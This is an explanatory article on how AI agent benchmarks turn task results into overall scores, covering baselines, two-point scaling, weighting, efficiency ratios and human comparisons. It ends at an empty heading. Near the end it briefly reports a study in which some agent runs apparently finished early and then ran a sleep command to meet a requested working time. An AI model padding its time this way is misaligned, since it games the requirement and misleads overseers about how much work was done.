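# How AI agent benchmarks combine task scores into an overall result

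## What an overall agent score is made of

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open web pages, edit files or run programs, then read the result and choose what to do next. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring each one. Testers run an agent on all the tasks and reduce the results to a single number, the total. This number appears on leaderboards, in product announcements and in arguments about how fast AI is improving. It depends on both what the agent did and how the benchmark's designers chose to count it. Computer engineers faced the same problem decades ago when they compared machines across several test programs, and so did the organisers of competitions between problem-solving programs.

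### What a single task yields

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and *Work Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), both treat an agent as a model and its harness working together. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. It can change an overall score substantially. In *AppSci-Bench*, by Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), models had to build working business agents for a simulated customer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached at best 11.9% in the researchers' own harness and 33.3% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. However, the vendors' harnesses used two to three times as many tokens, the fragments of text that vendors count to meter and charge for a model's work.

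Older tests of language models mostly marked an answer right or wrong. An agent's run gives the tester far more to record. The raw measure is whatever the tester records on a task before any scaling, and it may be success, accuracy, time in seconds or number of actions. One benchmark in the survey by Xu and colleagues has agents run a simulated online shop for a year and records the shop's total assets at the end. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, splits each game into levels and counts the actions in each level.

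Some benchmarks give partial credit for a task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records, that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It scores the final state of the computer against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, because pass-or-fail marking would give the same zero to an agent that got nowhere and to one that did nearly everything but skipped a final check. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and earned a partial score of 54.8%. People quote both kinds of score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, charts the share of tasks completed in full. OpenAI announced 72.6% for its GPT-6 Astra model, which is almost certainly a partial score, since the best full-completion figure on Steel.dev's tracker is 32.0%.

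Partial credit can be measured in several ways. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that gather and organise information from the web, divides each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into steps, and defines four scores on them. For example, a task might have two checkpoints, one with two steps, both correct, and one with eight steps, four of them correct.

- Strict success, which requires every step, gives 0.
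- The share of checkpoints complete in full is 1/2, or 0.50.
- The average fraction correct within each checkpoint is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75.
- The share of all steps correct is 6/10, or 0.60.

The choice of grader can also change which agent ranks first. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, looked at AgentRewardBench, where human experts and AI judges have labelled agents' runs as successes or failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first when a GPT-4o-mini judge labelled the runs.

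Agents also differ in how much time and money they use per task. *MMTB* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on audio, video and image files, lists cost and time per task in separate columns beside the success rates and leaves readers to weigh them. No weighing is needed when one model is both faster and more successful. OpenAI reported its 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is harder when the model with the higher score is slower or more expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine test suites, with a score of 65, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Whether a rival that scored 60 in five minutes would be the better agent depends on how much the time saved is worth.

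### From raw measure to total

A raw measure of 20 steps means little alone, because some tasks need five steps and others five hundred. Designers compare it with a baseline: the human, program or limit that serves as the reference for that task. Rescaling by one or more baselines produces a normalised score, which puts different tasks on a common scale. *1GC-7RC* (2026), in which agents carry out seven research tasks on one graphics card, takes the relative improvement over a baseline:

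(agent's score − baseline score) / baseline score,

with the sign reversed where lower is better. An agent that raises an accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 gets 0.20, and so does one that cuts an error from 0.50 to 0.40.

The natural normalised score for steps and time is the efficiency ratio, which is the baseline's steps or time divided by the agent's. A ratio of 0.5 means the agent needed twice as many steps or twice as much time as the baseline. The baseline need not be a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, divides the length of the shortest possible solution by the length of the agent's solution, and sets the ratio to zero when the agent fails.

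The next component is the penalty curve, the function that turns an efficiency ratio or running time into points. The simplest curve leaves the ratio as it is. Squaring the ratio penalizes inefficiency more, so an agent half as efficient as the human earns 0.25 instead of 0.50.

A cap and a floor are the highest and lowest values that one task may contribute. Without a cap, an agent that solves one task in a third of the human's steps scores 3 on it, so it averages 1 over three tasks even if it fails the other two completely. The *1GC-7RC* formula has no cap, so its two branches behave differently. Cutting an error to zero yields an improvement of 1, the maximum for that branch, while raising an accuracy from 0.10 to 0.90 yields 8.

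A weight is the share of the total score that a task or group of tasks determines. Weights can enter at several stages, and some are easy to overlook. *AlphaEval* (2026), which draws its tasks from companies' working use of agents, sets weights at three levels. Experts weight the checks within each task, tasks count equally within each domain, and the six domains count equally regardless of how many tasks each contains. A task in a five-task domain therefore determines 1/30 of the total, while a task in a twenty-task domain determines 1/120.

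The last step combines the tasks. With r for a task's efficiency ratio, f for the penalty curve with its cap and floor, and weights w that add up to 1, the common form is

total = w₁·f(r₁) + w₂·f(r₂) + … + wₙ·f(rₙ).

If the weights are equal, this is the ordinary mean. Some designers replace the sum with the median (the middle value when the scores are sorted) or the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores).

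The order of the calculations can matter as much as the calculations themselves. Suppose a human needs 10 steps for a task, and an agent takes 10 steps in one run and 30 in another. The ratios of human to agent steps are 1 and 0.33, which average 0.67. Averaging the agent's steps first gives 20, and a ratio of 0.50. The effect is more drastic in AppSci-Bench, where each model builds its business agent three times. For every test case, Srivastava and colleagues keep the lowest of the three builds' scores, then average over cases and then over the seven tasks. An unusable build scores zero on every case, so one such build in three reduces the score for the whole task to zero. This is a defensible way to measure reliability, but a reader who took the total for typical performance would badly underrate the models. Xu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to state the success threshold, the rule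 for partial credit, the baseline and the source of the weights, and a total is hard to interpret without all of them.

### Two agents and four tasks

In a simple example, a human needs 10 steps on each of four equally weighted tasks. Agent A finishes each task in 20 steps. Agent B finishes the first two in 10 steps each, finishes the third in 100 and fails the fourth. With the human as baseline and a failed run counting as zero, A's efficiency ratio is 0.5 on every task, and B's ratios are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.

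| Formula | Agent A | Agent B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion (share of tasks finished) | 100% | 75% | A |
| Mean efficiency ratio | 0.50 | 0.525 | B |
| Mean squared ratio | 0.25 | 0.5025 | B |
| Median ratio | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 0.50 | 0 | A |

For B, the mean is (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0)/4 and the mean squared ratio is (1 + 1 + 0.01 + 0)/4. The median of an even number of scores is halfway between the two middle ones, here 0.1 and 1. The geometric mean is zero because one of the scores is zero.

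Each agent's behaviour is the same in every row, but their order changes with the formula. B leads by only 0.025 on the plain mean, but it would stay ahead however many steps it took on the third task, because its two perfect scores out of four are already enough to match A.

The numbers for agents A and B are chosen to produce reversals, and published rankings are often steadier. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the mean of nine normalised metrics. Using the median instead gave a ranking whose rank correlation with the original was 0.974, where 1 means an identical order. With 13 models and no ties, that corresponds to one pair of neighbours swapping places. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which grades research reports written by agents, is less steady than *FinTrace* but steadier than the example of A and B. It scores reports on two tiers of criteria, "consensus"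 and "differentiating". Claude came first under all five weightings that kept both tiers, and also on the differentiating criteria alone, but GLM came first on the consensus criteria alone. Agents with similar profiles across tasks or metrics tend to keep their order when the formula changes, but agents as different as A and B may not.

### Ranking, distance from humans and usefulness

Whether A or B should get the higher total depends on what the total is for. People use totals to rank agents, to measure how far they are from human performance, and to predict how useful they will be. A formula that works well for one of these purposes can work badly for another.

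A score used only to rank agents can have arbitrary units and doesn't need a human baseline, but the tasks must be hard enough to separate the agents now competing. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that designers often calibrate benchmarks to compare new AI with older AI instead of with people. The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks alone.

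Measuring an agent's distance from human performance also requires the human to have a known score. In the four-task example, the human scores 1 under every efficiency formula, so A's mean of 0.50 means that A took twice as many steps as the human. B's mean of 0.525 has no such simple meaning, because B equals the human on two tasks, takes ten times as many steps on another and fails the last. A cap helps by stopping superhuman speed on one task from offsetting a shortfall elsewhere. A steep penalty curve makes the score harder to interpret. For example, the mean squared ratio gives A a quarter of the human's score, although A took only twice as many steps.

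To predict usefulness, a benchmark needs tasks that resemble the work in question and a pass mark close to what a customer or employer would accept. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Nearly finished work gets no credit, and the highest score in that report is 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. A high rank doesn't show that a model would pass such a test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

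An agent's usefulness also depends on its cost. Huang found that the best choice of agent on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, changed when the selection rule included cost. Cost changes the choice between A and B in the same way. Agent A finishes four tasks in 80 steps, or 20 per finished task. Agent B finishes three tasks in 120 steps, or 40 per finished task, not counting the steps it spends on the task it fails. A user who pays by the step would choose A, although B has the higher mean efficiency ratio.

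## The reference points a task score is measured against

In the example of agents A and B, every task was measured in steps, against the same baseline of a human who needed ten. Most agent benchmarks mix units. Bespoke Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 70.67% accuracy on one of its tasks, which used bird photographs, and an image fidelity of 41.28 decibels on another that involved speeding up a video generator. Averaging these two numbers would be meaningless, but two reference points per task are enough to make such results comparable.

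The method is called two-point scaling:

normalised score = (agent − low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

A task score is measured against two baselines, called anchors. An agent that matches the low anchor scores 0, and one that matches the high anchor scores 1. Suppose that on a four-choice quiz, guessing gets 0.25 of the answers right, humans get 0.85 and an agent gets 0.40. The agent's normalised score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(0.85 − 0.25), or 0.25. Dividing 0.40 by 0.85 would give 0.47, but the agent could get most of that by guessing. The same formula works when lower scores are better. If the starting program has an error of 0.40, an expert's program 0.20 and the agent's 0.25, the agent's normalised score is (0.25 − 0.40)/(0.20 − 0.40), or 0.75.

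The scale became familiar through video games. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind trained a program called DQN on 49 Atari games whose points differ enormously in size, and for each game they reported

100 × (DQN's points − points from random play) / (human's points − points from random play).

In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, random play scored 1.7 points, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2, which gives 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and the player must explore to find them, DQN scored no points, which gives 0%. Later researchers adopted the formula as the "human-normalised score" and continued to call 100% human level.

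### Choosing the two anchors

Random play suits games as a low anchor because anyone can measure it and it stays the same from year to year. It is little use for programming tasks, since random typing produces nothing that runs. Designers of such tasks often use working code instead. In *AgentHPOBench* (2026), agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs over a series of attempts. The low anchor is the result before the agent's first change, and the high anchor is a reference result for the program's code repository. A score of 0 means the agent did not improve the program, and a negative score means it made the program worse.

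Some designers set zero at the weakest result that any agent has produced. This keeps all the scores at or above zero, but a score of zero means only that an agent did as badly as the worst agent so far.

The high anchor affects the headline score more than the low anchor does. Researchers later proposed using the human world record as the high anchor for Atari games. In Breakout, the record is 864 points, and measuring against it lowers DQN's score from 1,327% to 46%. A typical human is the right anchor for a claim about ordinary work, but strong agents soon pass it. The best human or an expert's solution leaves more room above current agents but is less informative about how most people would do. A published record is even harder to beat because it is a whole field's best result, and it rises as the field advances.

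A score can also be measured against a whole crowd of people. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) placed their research agent on the leaderboards of 30 contests from Kaggle, a site for public data-science competitions. Its percentile rank, 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1) for an agent ranked R among N entries, averaged 81.5 after 24 hours of work. This figure depends on everyone who entered, including casual participants. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that each point is harder to gain near the top, so a rise from 80 to 85 is a bigger achievement than one from 40 to 45.

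### Three schemes from 2026

*1GC-7RC* averages relative improvements over the starting code. This measures each score against two reference points, but the formula states only the lower one, the starting code's result. On tasks where higher is better, the upper one is double that result, which gives a score of 1. On the image classification task, the starting code has an accuracy of 0.343, so the upper reference point is 0.686, and Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded it with an average of 0.690. On a task of predicting forest types from tabular data, the starting code already has an accuracy of 0.806, so the upper reference point is an impossible 1.612, and a perfect result would score only 0.24.

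These hidden reference points act as weights on the tasks. Image classification is one of seven tasks but supplies 48% of Opus 4.7's overall score of +0.302, while a forecasting task supplies 1%. Task scores also bear little relation to the share of errors removed. Opus 4.7 removed 53% of the starting code's errors in image classification and scored 1.01, but it removed 85% on the forest task and scored 0.20.

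Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, ask agents to invent better machine-learning methods. Each of the 140 tasks comes with at least three strong human-designed methods as baselines. The worst of them scores 0 and the best scores 0.5, which reserves half the scale for improvements on the best method. Two formulas fill in the rest. Where the raw measure has a natural limit, such as an accuracy of 1, let p be the fraction of the distance from the worst baseline to the limit that the agent covers, and p* the fraction that the best baseline covers. Then

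score = p^γ, with γ = log 0.5 / log p*,

and the exponent γ makes the best baseline come out at exactly 0.5. Where there is no natural limit, let q be the ordinary two-point score with the worst and best baselines as anchors. The formula then simplifies to

score = 2/(1 + 3^(−q)) − 1.

An agent that matches the best baseline has q = 1 and scores 0.5. An agent whose lead over the worst baseline is twice the best baseline's lead has q = 2 and scores 0.8. At q = 3 the score is 0.93, and it approaches 1 without reaching it as q grows.

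Lyu and colleagues re-implemented every baseline in the same code that the agents edit, so the anchors and the agents' results come from the same conditions. They rejected a task if a baseline failed to reproduce its published performance. The agents also receive the baselines' full code, so an agent could earn about 0.5 by submitting the best baseline unchanged. A score of 0.5 is therefore evidence that an agent can choose a good method, but not that it can invent one.

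The third scheme uses a logarithm. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, took 20 problems from machine-learning papers, each with a published record. Agents have 24 hours and one graphics processor to match it. The low anchor is the worst score that any agent obtained in any run, and the high anchor is the record. Before scaling, a function φ transforms all three numbers:

score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(record) − φ(worst)), with φ(x) = −log₁₀|x − optimum|.

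For accuracy, where the optimum is 1, φ converts 0.9 to 1, 0.99 to 2 and 0.999 to 3. Lupidi and colleagues want a step from 0.99 to 0.999 to count as much as one from 0.9 to 0.99, since each cuts the distance to the optimum tenfold. This is a reasonable way to treat reliability, because the last errors are often the hardest to remove.

It also depends on the optimum being a meaningful target. A perfect result has distance zero and an infinite score, and a single infinite score makes an average useless. Errors in a test's answer key can also put the optimum out of reach. Srivastava and colleagues had an AI judge check the answer key for one AppSci-Bench task, a review of documents for policy violations. It judged that the listed answers followed from the policy given to builders in only 28 of 50 cases. The judge may be wrong about some of the other 22, but no builder could be expected to score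 close to 1 on such a task.

### One result on four scales

Raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 is a 5.6% gain in accuracy and a 50% cut in the error rate, from 0.10 to 0.05. Under the *1GC-7RC* formula, the same agent would therefore score 0.056 if the designer records accuracy and 0.50 if the designer records error.

The schemes differ just as much when they use the same anchors. In the table below, the low anchor is an accuracy of 0.90 and the high anchor is 0.99. Relative improvement uses only the low anchor.

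| Agent's accuracy | Relative improvement | Linear two-point scale | AIRS-Bench formula | MLS-Bench formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.056 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.995 | 0.106 | 1.06 | 1.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.999 | 0.110 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.94 |

With a low anchor of 0.90 accuracy and a high anchor at the record of 0.99, an agent at 0.95 gets a linear score of 0.56. Its logarithmic score is 0.30 (log 2/log 10), because it halves the low anchor's errors while the record cuts them tenfold. Its score under the MLS-Bench formula is close to zero. The formula fixes the best baseline's score at 0.5. Because that baseline covers 90% of the distance to perfect accuracy, this requires an exponent of 6.6, which pushes lower scores toward zero. Above the high anchor, the linear score rises little. An agent with a tenth of the record's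 errors scores 1.10, against 2.00 on the logarithmic scale.

These differences can change a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks with these anchors, and agent C scores 0.95 on both while agent D scores 0.90 on the first and 0.99 on the second. C leads by 0.56 to 0.50 on the linear scale, but D leads by 0.50 to 0.30 on the logarithmic scale, which gives more credit for near-perfection on one task and less for moderate gains on both.

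The published results of *1GC-7RC* contain a milder case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is second with +0.293, just ahead of GPT 5.5 with +0.287. Five of the seven tasks use measures that run from 0 to 1, where higher is better. If the formula used the reduction in error on those five, the two models would swap places, with GPT 5.5 at 0.433 and Sonnet 4.6 at 0.431. Opus 4.7 would stay first with 0.440. Under either formula, the gap between Sonnet and GPT is too small to rank one above the other.

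### Narrow gaps and moving anchors

Two-point scaling divides by the gap between the anchors, so a narrow gap magnifies small differences. In the forecasting task of *1GC-7RC*, which involves predicting the temperatures of electricity transformers, the starting code has an error of 0.384, and the benchmark's paper lists an error of 0.375 from earlier research as a reference. The paper leaves such references out of its formula because they come from different experimental conditions. If 0.384 and 0.375 were the anchors, Opus 4.7's error of 0.3761 would score 0.88 and Opus 4.6's error of 0.3895 would score −0.61. Averaged over the benchmark's seven tasks, that difference of 1.49 would separate their totals by 0.21, while their published totals differ by 0.021.

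Much of the difference might also be due to chance. The standard deviation of Opus 4.6's error across its five runs was 0.0068, which is 0.76 on the rescaled measure.

*AgentHPOBench* limits every task score to the range from −1 to 1, expressly to reduce the influence of tasks with a small gap between anchors. This helps when an agent's result goes past the higher of two close anchors. With anchors at 0.900 and 0.902, a result of 0.910 would otherwise score 5 and outweigh several ordinary tasks. The limits would not change the forecasting example, because 0.88 and −0.61 are both already within the range. A designer can avoid that problem only by choosing anchors with a gap much larger than the usual variation between runs.

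Reference points taken from other entrants' results have a different problem, because they move when the entrants change. On the AIRS-Bench scale, an agent with an accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.30 if the worst result is 0.90 and the record is 0.99. If a new agent then gets an accuracy of 0.50, the low reference point drops and the first agent's score rises to 0.59, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

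The order of two agents can change in the same way. Agents C and D had overall linear scores of 0.56 and 0.50. Suppose a third agent gets 0.50 on the first task, where C has 0.95 and D has 0.90. The linear scores on that task become 0.92 for C and 0.82 for D, so C's advantage there shrinks from 0.56 to 0.10. The second task is unchanged, and D now leads overall by 0.91 to 0.74.

This matters for comparisons over time. The best of the 14 agents that Lupidi and colleagues tested in February 2026 averaged 0.40. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.684 for a later agent on AIRS-Bench, and up to 0.729 when a second model helps it choose which experiments to run. The scores within the second paper can be compared as long as its agents share the same anchors. The rise from 0.40 to 0.684 can be read as progress only if both teams also used the same worst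 scores.

Freezing the anchors solves this problem. Foster and colleagues describe the high anchor as the record at the time of AIRS-Bench's publication, so it stays fixed. But as records are broken, a score of 1 no longer means matching the best known result. This has already happened on 6 of the 20 tasks, where Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent beat the published record.

### What "100% of human level" assumes

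A normalised score of 100% means the agent's result equals the high anchor. Whether that result is also human-level depends on which people produced the anchor, whether their failures counted, what tools and time they had, and how the designers summarised those people's results.

A human reference score can come from a single person, as the Atari anchor did from one professional games tester. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 25 data-analysis tasks, each with a "human baseline". This baseline is the score of one notebook, a script that a Kaggle user had published, which the researchers reran after a language model removed its unnecessary parts. They chose the notebooks mainly for the complexity of their code, so the baseline is not necessarily an especially accurate analysis. An agent passes if it equals or beats that score, and the three best agents passed 40% of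 the tasks. A simulated user also gave the agents the notebook author's decisions and knowledge of the data, in about eight insights per task. A pass therefore shows that an agent could follow one person's guidance and match that person's result, which is a narrower claim than human-level performance at data analysis.

Leaving out people who fail raises the human reference score. Suppose ten people try a task, four finish with an average score of 0.9, and six score 0. The average across all ten is 0.36. An agent that averages 0.45 over all its runs is at 50% of human level if only the finishers count, and 125% if everyone does. Published records are an extreme case, since researchers rarely publish attempts that fell short.

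Differences in tools and time can favour either the humans or the agent. The Atari tester had about two hours of practice on each game, while DQN had the equivalent of about 38 days. AIRS-Bench often favours the humans, because research teams could work on a record for months, while the agents had one day, one processor and a local store of pretrained models, none newer than 2021. An agent that scores 0.7 under those conditions might do far better than a typical researcher would in a day, but AIRS-Bench does not measure what a researcher would achieve in that time.

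Averaging over tasks also hides differences between them. DQN scored 1,327% on Breakout and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where it never earned a point. The average of the two is 664%. Atari researchers often report the median score across games instead.

Srivastava and colleagues provide an unusually detailed human comparison for AppSci-Bench, their agent-building benchmark. For each of the seven tasks, two people who had not written the task attempted it, with a soft limit of four hours. The table compares their scores with the average of three successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8.

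| Task | Lower human score | Higher human score | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Questions about customer records | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
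| Mean | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Opus 4.8 reaches 93% of the mean of all fourteen human attempts. It reaches 81% when compared with the higher human score on each task, and 109% when compared with the lower one. All three figures are correct, so a headline could call the model either below or above human level. The model beats the higher human score only on slides, but it beats the lower one on four tasks and ties it on a fifth.

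The agent's column leaves out failed builds. If one build in four failed and counted as zero, a mean of 0.54 would fall to 0.40, or 70% of the human mean. The model's total of 39.9% in the main ranking is not comparable with the human mean of 58%, because that ranking keeps only the lowest of three scores for each test case.

The participants could also use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with Opus 4.8, the model they were being compared with. The 93% therefore compares the model working alone with people who could use it as an assistant. The study had no unaided participants, so this figure is closer to a measure of what a person adds to Opus 4.8 than of how the model compares with an unaided human. People probably helped partly by asking better questions. They uncovered 83% of the requirements that the simulated customer revealed only when asked, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8,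 and within a task, AI builds tended to score higher when the AI had uncovered more of these requirements.

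## Counting time, steps and cost relative to a human

People had about four hours for each AppSci-Bench task, but the benchmark compares their work with Opus 4.8's only on quality. Time-normalised scoring also counts the time or steps taken, in one of three ways. The first divides the human's time or steps by the agent's, which gives the efficiency ratio. The second gives both the same amount of time and compares their results. The third repeats that comparison at many time limits and reports quality as a curve. The ratio suits tasks with a clear finish, such as filling in a form. Equal time limits and curves suit open-ended tasks, such as speeding up a program, where more work can usually improve the result.

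### From path length to completion time

The best-known efficiency ratio comes from robot navigation, where a robot has to find its way to a goal in an unfamiliar building. A success rate gives the same credit to a robot that drives straight there and one that searches every room first. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, therefore recommended multiplying success by an efficiency ratio. They called the result Success weighted by Path Length:

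SPL = average over all attempts of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ).

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the robot's route. The maximum in the denominator caps each attempt's score at 1, since a robot succeeds if it stops close enough to the goal and its route can therefore be slightly shorter than ℓ.

Anderson and colleagues give three examples of SPL scores. A robot that reaches half its goals by the shortest route scores 0.5. A robot that reaches all of them by routes twice as long also scores 0.5, so SPL alone doesn't distinguish the two. A robot that reaches half of them by routes twice as long scores 0.25. The shortest route is a demanding baseline, because finding it takes a map that the robot doesn't have. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex, unfamiliar buildings, and suggested measuring people's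 SPL to calibrate the scale.

SPL counts metres, so a robot can stand still or turn on the spot at no cost. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, replaced the lengths with times:

SCT = average over all attempts of S × T / max(C, T),

where C is the robot's completion time and T is the shortest possible time, given how the robot moves. A robot that follows the shortest route but stands still for half the time has an SPL of 1 and an SCT of at most 0.5.

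This correction reversed a ranking when Yokoyama and colleagues compared two robots with the same top speed and turning rate, one that has to stop before it turns and one that can steer while moving. On simulated routes that every version of both robots completed, the stop-and-turn robot scored higher on SPL (94.9 against 91.6 out of 100) but lower on SCT (71.8 against 93.7). The steering robot took wider curves, which were longer but quicker. In a real apartment, the steering robot averaged 48 seconds per trip and the stop-and-turn robot averaged 74.

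The fastest time is harder to find than the shortest route, because it depends on the robot's speed and turning rate. It could also make comparisons unfair, because a slow robot measured against its own fastest time could score 1 by going as fast as it can. Yokoyama and colleagues avoided this by using the steering robot's fastest time as the baseline for both robots.

### OSWorld-Human and the size of a step

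*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) applied an efficiency ratio to OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications. Two computer science students worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each task and checked each other's work. The baseline is therefore close to the minimum, and a typical user would probably take more steps.

Their Weighted Efficiency Score (WES) begins with the successful runs:

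WES⁺ = average over all tasks of r × (human steps / agent steps),

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This resembles SPL without the cap, so an agent that finds a shortcut can score above 1 on a task. A second factor then penalises steps wasted on failures:

WES = WES⁺ × (1 − F/M),

where F is the average number of steps in the agent's failed runs and M is the most steps it may take. If WES⁺ is 0.30 and the failed runs average 20 steps out of a possible 50, WES is 0.30 × 0.6, or 0.18. Abhyankar and colleagues wanted to favour agents that fail quickly over agents that use up all their steps.

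F depends on the length of the failed runs but not their number, so an agent that completes 368 tasks perfectly and uses all its steps on the one it fails gets a WES of zero. M is each agent's own step limit, so a developer could increase the score by raising a limit that the agent rarely reaches. If the agent's failed runs end after 40 steps on average whatever the limit, raising the limit from 50 to 100 increases the multiplier from 0.2 to 0.6, which triples the score.

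Agent S2 running on Google's Gemini 2.5 performed best of the 16 agents. It completed 41.4% of the tasks, but its WES was 15.6%. Ranking the agents by WES instead of by tasks completed mostly gave the same order, but some agents changed places. For example, UI-TARS-72B-DPO completed fewer tasks than InfantAgent (23.7% to 35.0%) but had a higher WES (11.0% to 8.4%).

Agent S2's score fell again, to 9.6%, when the human baseline counted groups of actions. A group contains all the actions a person could carry out correctly from the same view of the screen. Clicking a text field, typing a word and pressing Enter are three actions but one group. In one example from Abhyankar and colleagues, grouping reduces 11 steps to 2.

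Agent S2 behaved the same under both counts, but its score fell because grouping shortened the human's count by a larger proportion than the agent's. This effect varies by application. Grouping reduces the average human count from 13.2 to 4.5 for spreadsheet tasks, but only from 2.8 to 2.0 for image editing. Suppose an agent needs twice as many single actions as the human in both applications, and grouping doesn't shorten its count. Its ratio would fall from 0.50 to 0.17 for spreadsheets, but only to 0.36 for image editing.

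Grouping actions makes sense for estimating delay. In Agent S2, the model's planning and reflection took 76% to 96% of the time on a task, depending on the application, and happened at every step. An agent that made one plan for several actions would save much of that time. Counting single actions is better for measuring how many clicks an agent wastes.

Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These figures match 41.4 divided by 15.6 and by 9.6, so they reflect both extra steps and the penalty for failures. If Agent S2's failed runs used half its allowed steps, for example, its WES⁺ would be 31.2%. The ratio of human steps to its own would then average 0.75 on the tasks it completed, or roughly a third more steps than the human.

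### Giving people and agents the same time

An efficiency ratio needs a finishing point, and much research work has none. RE-Bench, published in 2024 by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, fixes the time instead. It has seven machine-learning research tasks, scored so that the starting program gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. It also has data from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts, who were told to get the highest score they could in that time. They could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

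Whether agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were the total across separate attempts, of which only the best counted, so that result doesn't show what an expert could do in 32 hours of continuous work.

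*PaperBench* (2025), a test of replicating machine-learning papers, shows a similar pattern. OpenAI's o1 model led in the early hours, but people overtook it after 24 hours. People's scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because they were still reading the paper. Both results come from models that are now old, and a current model would probably stay ahead for longer or might not be overtaken.

Equal time limits are not always fair to people. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, gave people 12 minutes per task, about as long as many of the agents took. These people completed no task in full, although human experts had written all the reference answers in sessions that typically lasted one to two hours. In *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark for building engineering, agents averaged nine minutes per run, while engineers reported 8 to 160 working hours per task. The agents matched or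 beat the engineer on three of eight tasks. A nine-minute limit would show little about the engineers' ability. Scoring agents by an uncapped ratio of human time to agent time would be little better, because even eight hours divided by nine minutes is about 53, so one success could outweigh dozens of failures.

Agents may also leave much of an equal budget unused. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents could check their remaining time, tokens and computing budget at any moment, but left most of each unused. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. Elapsed time also doesn't prove that an agent was working. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for set periods. GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, compared with 2.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose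 transcripts they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command.

A time limit can change an agent's score even if the agent never reaches it. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. On a 100-point scale, it scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight. Most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and no run in either group reached its limit. Opus seems to plan its work around the deadline it is given, so benchmarks that give it different time limits may get different results for the same task.

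### Scores as curves over budgets

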